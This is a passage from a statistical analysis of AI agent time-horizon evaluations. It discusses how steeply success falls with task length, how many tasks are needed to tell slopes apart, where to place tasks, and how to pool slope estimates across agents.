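Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's data and obtained a fall of 1.08 per tenfold increase, four times their own figure. This is a β of 0.47 in natural-log units, about half of what METR usually finds. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives an average β of roughly 0.6 per doubling on the original suite, which is 0.87 in natural-log units, or 2.0 per tenfold increase.

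The likely explanation is that the refit combined all agents into one curve. The main equation in the workplace study has no separate term for each AI model, and combining agents with very different horizons flattens the curve. If METR's agents were spread evenly over the nearly 12 doublings of horizon between GPT-2 and o3, combining them would reduce a slope of 0.87 to about 0.55.

Combining models did not noticeably flatten the workplace slope. With the same controls for raters' backgrounds, the slope was 0.25 per tenfold increase with a term for each model and 0.24 without one. The workplace curve is therefore about one-seventh as steep as METR's, rather than a quarter as steep.

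### Why is the workplace curve so flat?

The absence of very short tasks explains little of the difference. When Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks from METR's data, the slope fell only from 1.08 to 0.99.

They also argue that errors in the workers' time estimates can't be the cause, because they would have to be implausibly large. In their simulation, a slope of 1.08 falls to 0.27 only if the median error is 5.5-fold. But the simulation takes the reported durations as correct and adds error to them, when they already include the workers' errors. The true durations must therefore be less spread out than the reported ones. With the reported spread held fixed, the attenuation formula gives the same drop in slope at a median error of only about 2.4-fold. METR researchers' estimates have a median error of about 2-fold by Barry's main figure.

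Timing error is therefore a stronger alternative explanation for the gap than the simulation suggests. But it would explain the whole gap only if about three-quarters of the variation in reported log durations were classical error.

To explain the gap, Mertens and colleagues favor a difference in the kind of task. METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers, while many workplace tasks are open-ended. Subject matter alone probably can't explain the gap, because the slope for computer and mathematical jobs was 0.29, with a standard error of 0.06. The estimates for the 22 job families range from a fall of 0.39 to a rise of 0.21, and Mertens and colleagues conclude that they differ sharply. But by a standard test on the published figures, chance would produce this much variation about 12% of the time.

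Grading may also flatten the curve. METR's tests usually check whether a solution works, whereas a worker reading a short answer has to judge whether a manager would accept it. If workers reject a fifth of answers for reasons unrelated to task length, such as style, the slope among the remaining answers, measured at the average success rate, would be 0.43 instead of 0.27. Workers may also find it harder to spot mistakes in answers to long tasks, which would flatten the curve further.

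The self-contained prompts could matter even more. A 20-hour task at work may be mostly finding information, talking to colleagues and revising drafts. The study's prompt supplies the information, and the model writes a single answer of at most 700 words. If workers still count the work that the test leaves out in their time estimates, the recorded duration grows much faster than the difficulty of the test. The word limit might have the opposite effect by hurting answers to long tasks, but 84% of answers were under 600 words. Testing the same examples with files, software and several rounds of interaction would show how much the format matters.

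Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI is unlikely to overtake workers suddenly across large groups of tasks. The flat curve supports this for averages over many tasks, but each worker does only some of them, and those could still have sharp thresholds. If every task had one, a β of 0.12 would mean that, among equally long tasks, a difference in difficulty of one standard deviation had the same effect as a two-million-fold difference in duration. Duration would then be almost useless for predicting which tasks AI can do. Each model answered a given example only once, and one worker rated the answer, so the study cannot show how abruptly success on a single task changes.

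### Other domains

METR's cross-domain study also found that the slope depends heavily on the kind of task. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the slope was much steeper than METR's usual value, perhaps because the hard problems are harder in ways other than length. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, success depended strongly on the time humans needed for GPT-4 Turbo, but only weakly for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. METR cautions that GPQA Diamond has few questions and a narrow range of times.

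Video length had little effect on accuracy in answering questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for those of 30 to 60 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.2. But video length is a poor measure of how long a person would need, since they can skip through a long video to find the answer.

METR's main comparison is skewed toward steeper domains. It leaves out a benchmark if more than half the models have a β below 0.25 per doubling, because human time then predicts difficulty too poorly for a horizon to be meaningful. The workplace slope is only 0.08 per doubling. For benchmarks with only an overall score, including the computer-use benchmark OSWorld, METR assumes its usual slope, so these results provide no evidence about steepness.

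Mathematical puzzles give some of the steepest curves. The 50% and 80% horizons in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* imply a β between 1.2 and 2.9 for its 17 base models, with a median of about 1.9.

| Tasks | β | Transition width in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace tasks, all models combined | 0.12 | 54 |
| METR's original suite, average agent | 0.87 | 7.3 |
| Project Euler, median model | 1.9 | 3.3 |

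The puzzles may have steeper curves because they are more alike than METR's tasks, so that puzzles with equal human times differ less in difficulty. But there are only 50 puzzles, and the slopes depend on which solvers' times are used. GPT-5.4 has a β of 1.2 when the times come from the five fastest human solvers of each puzzle and 0.76 when they come from the fifty fastest, while the slope for Claude Opus 4.6 hardly changes.

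## How much data would separate a sharp threshold from a gradual one?

Error in the slope β means we can't be sure how long agents would keep succeeding only some of the time at a given kind of task. It also determines how many tasks METR would need to distinguish a steep curve from a shallow one.

### From slope to calendar time

For an agent near the ceiling of METR's suite, the relative error in β is about 31% if only the 79 task families count as independent. The interval given earlier for β = 0.6, from 0.23 to 0.97, is symmetric around the estimate. Transition widths depend on 1/β, so multiplying and dividing the estimate by the same factor suits them better and gives an interval from 0.33 to 1.1. The table converts this second interval into the time that success on tasks of a fixed length would take to rise from 10% to 90%, using METR's two doubling times and, between them, the four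 months that Moss gives for METR's recent trend.

| β | Doublings of horizon | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 19 | 4.7 years | 6.5 years | 10.4 years |
| 0.6 | 10.6 | 2.6 years | 3.5 years | 5.7 years |
| 1.1 | 5.8 | 1.4 years | 1.9 years | 3.1 years |

With a doubling time of four months, the agent's results are compatible with a period of partial success lasting anywhere from two to more than six years. The uncertainty in β changes the length of this period by a factor of 3.4, while the choice between METR's two doubling times changes it by a factor of 2.2.

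All these figures assume that horizons keep doubling at a steady rate. Suppose β is 0.6 and the first doubling takes four months. At a steady rate, the rise from 10% to 90% takes 42 months. It takes 27 months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the one before, and about 70 months if each is 10% longer.

METR's data can't show which of these is closer to the truth. Moss fitted four shapes for the growth of ability over time: a straight line, which means steadily doubling horizons, two accelerating curves and one that levels off. All four predicted METR's results about equally well, each with an average squared error of 0.067, but their forecasts diverge. The curve that levels off almost never reaches a one-month horizon, while the other three always reach it eventually. Kwa objected that Moss had used only the TH1.1 data, and that some of the shapes would fit the trend since 2019 badly. Moss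 then refitted all four to the combined data from both suites and still found little difference in fit.

### How many tasks a test would need

A power calculation gives the number of observations that a study needs to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a certain size. The one below is a new calculation based on the information formula from earlier. It tests one agent's fitted slope against a fixed alternative that is r times as steep. If the relative error of β is c/√n for n independent tasks, the required number is

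n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · c² / (ln r)²

The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The constant c is 1.5 for tasks at the ideal lengths, 1.86 for an agent in the middle of an evenly spread suite, and 2.77 for the agent whose 12-hour horizon is near the ceiling. The last two values assume β = 0.6.

| Slopes to tell apart | Ideal task lengths | Evenly spread, agent mid-suite | Evenly spread, agent near the ceiling |
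|---|---|---|---|
| β and 2β | 37 | 56 | 125 |
| β and 1.5β | 110 | 165 | 365 |
| β and 1.2β | 540 | 820 | 1,800 |

With β = 0.6 and horizons doubling every four months, the two transitions being compared take 3.5 years and 21 months in the first row, and 3.5 years and 2.9 years in the last.

TH1.1 is equivalent to between 79 and 228 independent tasks. For the agent near the ceiling, METR would therefore have a 61% to 97% chance of detecting a twofold difference in slope, but only a 9% to 17% chance of detecting a 20% difference. The ten public agent benchmarks in *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), a paper on testing agents with fewer tasks, have between 45 and 607 tasks each, fewer than the 820 evenly spread tasks needed to detect a 20% difference.

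The numbers in the table are on the low side for three reasons:

- They use the error for the shallower slope. If the steeper one is true, the whole fall in success happens over fewer task lengths, so fewer tasks are informative. A twofold difference then takes about 72 tasks mid-suite and 173 near the ceiling.
- The alternative slope is assumed to be known exactly. Comparing two agents whose slopes are both estimated takes twice as many tasks if their errors are independent, or 1.24 times as many if the errors have the correlation of 0.38 that Kwa and colleagues found in agents' results.
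- The formula treats errors as normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that error bars based on this approximation are usually far too narrow with fewer than a few hundred data points.

Sample sizes calculated for average scores don't apply to slopes. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a 2-percentage-point improvement with 80% power takes about 9 benchmark runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Those runs reduce only the noise on a fixed set of tasks, but a slope is supposed to hold for other tasks too.

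### Errors that more tasks would not reduce

The power calculation covers only sampling error. With enough tasks, the fitted β converges to a value, but that value can still be wrong.

Errors in human times are one cause of distortion in the fitted slope. If researchers had estimated every time in a suite covering METR's full range, a true slope of 1 would appear as about 0.78. That distortion is larger than the 20% difference that 1,800 tasks are meant to detect.

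Fitting the wrong curve shape has a similar effect. If the local slope changes with task length, a larger suite only gives a more precise average of different slopes. Adding longer tasks may even change the answer, because Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why they should follow the roughly straight line found so far. The relation between human time and difficulty could be unusually flat or steep beyond 30 hours.

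Differences between tasks of equal length matter most for telling a sharp threshold from a gradual one. The average curve gives only a lower limit on how steep the curves for individual tasks are, no matter how many tasks METR adds.

Faulty tasks also limit what METR can measure at very high success rates. Kwa estimates in a January 2026 note for METR that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or unfair. If 2% were, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

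### Where to place the tasks

Statisticians have studied for decades how to choose test points for a logistic curve, mostly for experiments that give different doses of a drug or poison. *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models* (Khuri, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2006) reviews this work. Under the most common criterion, the joint precision of the curve's position and slope, the best design has two test points placed symmetrically around the 50% point.

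*Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) puts these points at log-odds of ±1.54, or success rates of about 82% and 18%. These are closer to 50% than the 92% and 8% that are best for estimating the slope alone. For METR, using 82% and 18% would raise the number of tasks needed to detect a twofold difference in slope from 37 to 47, but would reduce the error in the horizon by about a quarter. Tasks with success rates near 90% and 10% provide 99% of the maximum information about the slope, so the rates don't have to be exactly 92% and 8%.

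METR can't place tasks at 18% success if the agent solves more than a third of the longest ones. *Support points of locally optimal designs for nonlinear models with two parameters* (2009) proves that two points are still enough then, and that one of them may have to be at the edge of the available range. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon and β = 0.6, the best design for estimating the slope would have a third of the tasks at 30 hours and two-thirds at about 7 minutes. This design would need about 59 independent tasks, instead of 125, to detect a twofold difference in slope.

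This design is a poor choice in practice. Seven-minute tasks fall in the middle of the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, and failures on such short tasks may reflect carelessness or wrong human times. Testing at only two task lengths also can't reveal a wrong curve shape, because a two-parameter curve can match any two success rates exactly, as long as the rate is lower on the longer tasks.

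The best task lengths also depend on the slope that the test is supposed to measure. If METR placed tasks for a β of 0.6 and the true value was 1.2, each task would provide only 42% of the maximum information. Khuri and colleagues describe several ways to handle this. Researchers can start from a best guess, average over a range of plausible slopes, or work in stages and use each round of results to place the next tasks. Working in stages is practical only if results arrive quickly. METR can run agents quickly, but building tasks and timing people on them is slow, so it would need a large pool of finished tasks to choose from.

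The usual adaptive methods would choose the wrong tasks from that pool for estimating a slope. Psychologists measuring perception often use a staircase, which makes the next trial harder after a success and easier after a failure. The trials then gather around the 50% point, where they provide almost no information about steepness. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* compares several adaptive methods in simulations. They found the threshold about equally well, but PSI, which also tests at high and low success rates, estimated the slope best. Its advantage may be exaggerated, since the simulated observers often followed the same type of curve that PSI assumes.

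### What different studies would settle

| Design | What it could settle | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| More task families | Whether the average curve has, say, a β of 0.6 or 1.2 | How steep single tasks are |
| Tasks near 10% and 90% success | The same, with fewer tasks | The shape of the curve between them |
| Several baselines per task | How much timing errors flatten the curve | Why equally long tasks differ in difficulty |
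| Repeated runs in separate batches | How much one agent's chances vary between tasks of equal length | Whether its successor finds the same tasks hard |
| One task built at several lengths | Whether errors build up as a task goes on | How success changes as agents improve |
| One fixed task, many generations of agents | Whether success on that task jumps | Whether other tasks behave the same way |

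METR's move to its second task suite is the best evidence of how much extra tasks help. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate after the number of tasks of eight hours or more roughly doubled. The gain did not last, because better agents soon arrived. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the new suite as nearly saturated.

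Over METR's full range, a true slope of 1 would appear about 22% too shallow with estimated times, 13% with one successful human baseline per task and 5% with three. Whether it is better to time more people on each task or to build more tasks depends on the size of the suite. With 300 successful baselines, 300 independent tasks with one baseline each would give a total error of about 17% for a mid-suite agent, compared with 19% for 100 tasks with three each. With 900 baselines, 300 tasks with three each would give about 12%, compared with 15% for 900 tasks with one each. Including the cost of building tasks would favor more baselines per task.

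Zhao's method, discussed earlier, uses pairs of runs on the same task and can show whether single tasks are steeper than the average curve. It needs at least two runs per task, and a third allows a check on the model. Three runs on many tasks are therefore more useful than a hundred runs on a few. Spreading the runs over separate batches removes errors shared by runs launched together, but not errors that persist across batches.

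Testers also have to fix the number of runs in advance. In one of Zhao's examples, the true value of 1/k is 1, but the estimate rises to 1.14 if harder tasks are more likely to get repeated runs and to 1.73 if easier tasks are. Dropping tasks that all agents or no agents solve also biases the result, by 0.15 to 0.32 in his simulations. Testers who can't run the whole suite should therefore choose tasks without looking at agents' results, as all fourteen main selection methods in *Evaluating More with Less* do.

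Testing shortened versions of one task at several lengths keeps the subject and style of work the same, so differences between tasks can't be mistaken for an effect of length. Zhao adds that testers could insert errors partway through. Comparing runs with and without these errors would show whether an agent recovers from its mistakes or one mistake leads to others.

Testing one task across generations of agents addresses the threshold question most directly, and AISI's cyber ranges already come close to this design. With one agent for each doubling of horizon, six independent runs per agent are enough to tell a slope of 0.8 on a single task from a slope of 1.6. If the horizon doubles every four months, waiting for a transition with a slope of 0.8 would take more than two and a half years. Testers could avoid much of the wait by running a new task on older agents, as long as developers keep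 those agents available.

The calculation assumes that success on the task depends only on an agent's general ability. If agents also differ by about one unit of log-odds in how well a particular task suits them, even unlimited runs of one agent give only about as much information as four independent runs. Testers would have to follow dozens of tasks and give each its own slope. The tasks would also have to stay out of training data for years, or a sudden jump could come from a developer training on them.

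### Pooling slopes across agents

Building tasks is expensive, so it is tempting to get more out of the results that already exist. A hierarchical Bayesian model assumes that agents' true slopes are scattered around a common average, and pulls each agent's estimate towards that average. On a log scale, an agent's own estimate gets a weight of

τ²/(τ² + s²)

where s is its sampling error and τ is the real spread of slopes between agents. The common average gets the rest of the weight.

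Claude Opus 4.6 is an example of how much depends on τ. Its own β is 0.59, while the shared slope from Barry's fit is about 0.84. The table assumes a sampling error of 31%, treats the average as exact, and converts widths into time at four months per doubling.

| Assumed real spread between agents (τ) | Weight on the agent's own estimate | Pooled β | 95% interval for β | Time from 10% to 90% success |
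|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 0.81 | 0.67 to 0.98 | 2.2 to 3.1 years |
| 30% | 48% | 0.71 | 0.46 to 1.08 | 2.0 to 4.6 years |
| 60% | 79% | 0.64 | 0.37 to 1.09 | 1.9 to 5.7 years |
| No pooling | 100% | 0.59 | 0.32 to 1.08 | 2.0 to 6.6 years |

In the first row, pooling makes the interval less than half as wide without any new data. The extra precision comes from assuming that Opus 4.6 resembles other agents. In Barry's tests in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), predictions were best when all agents had the same slope, which supports a small τ. But most of those agents were weaker than Opus 4.6, and using a small τ to study whether the curve changes at the frontier largely assumes that it doesn't.

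Psychologists make a similar compromise. *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds* (Serrano-Pedraza, Vancleef and colleagues, 2020) notes that researchers often fix the slope in advance, because estimating it along with the threshold takes many more trials. A wrong choice of slope can bias the threshold estimate. *Random-effects psychophysics for studying individual differences in perception and cognition* instead pools people's curves in a hierarchical model, and finds that testing at three fixed levels of difficulty is enough to estimate individuals accurately. Experimenters can set those levels precisely, but METR has to rely on how long tasks take humans, which is a much rougher guide to difficulty.

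Specialists in AI evaluation disagree about using Bayesian methods for small samples. Bowyer and colleagues recommend some of these methods and provide software for them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a statistics package called evalstats, acknowledges that Bayesian methods are more principled in small studies and can use prior information, but chooses non-Bayesian ones. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), on ending evaluations early, uses a hierarchical model to decide individual comparisons that could not be decided from their own data. For slopes, such a decision would be only as reliable as the assumption that the agents are alike. A simple safeguard is to repeat the analysis with several values of τ. If the conclusion changes, as it might in the table, there is not enough data to settle the question.

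Priors would matter even more in a model that also estimates each task's true human time. According to Moss, METR's public files contain only the average of the successful baselines for each task, so the result would depend mainly on the prior. METR could reduce this dependence by publishing the individual times, without building any new tasks.
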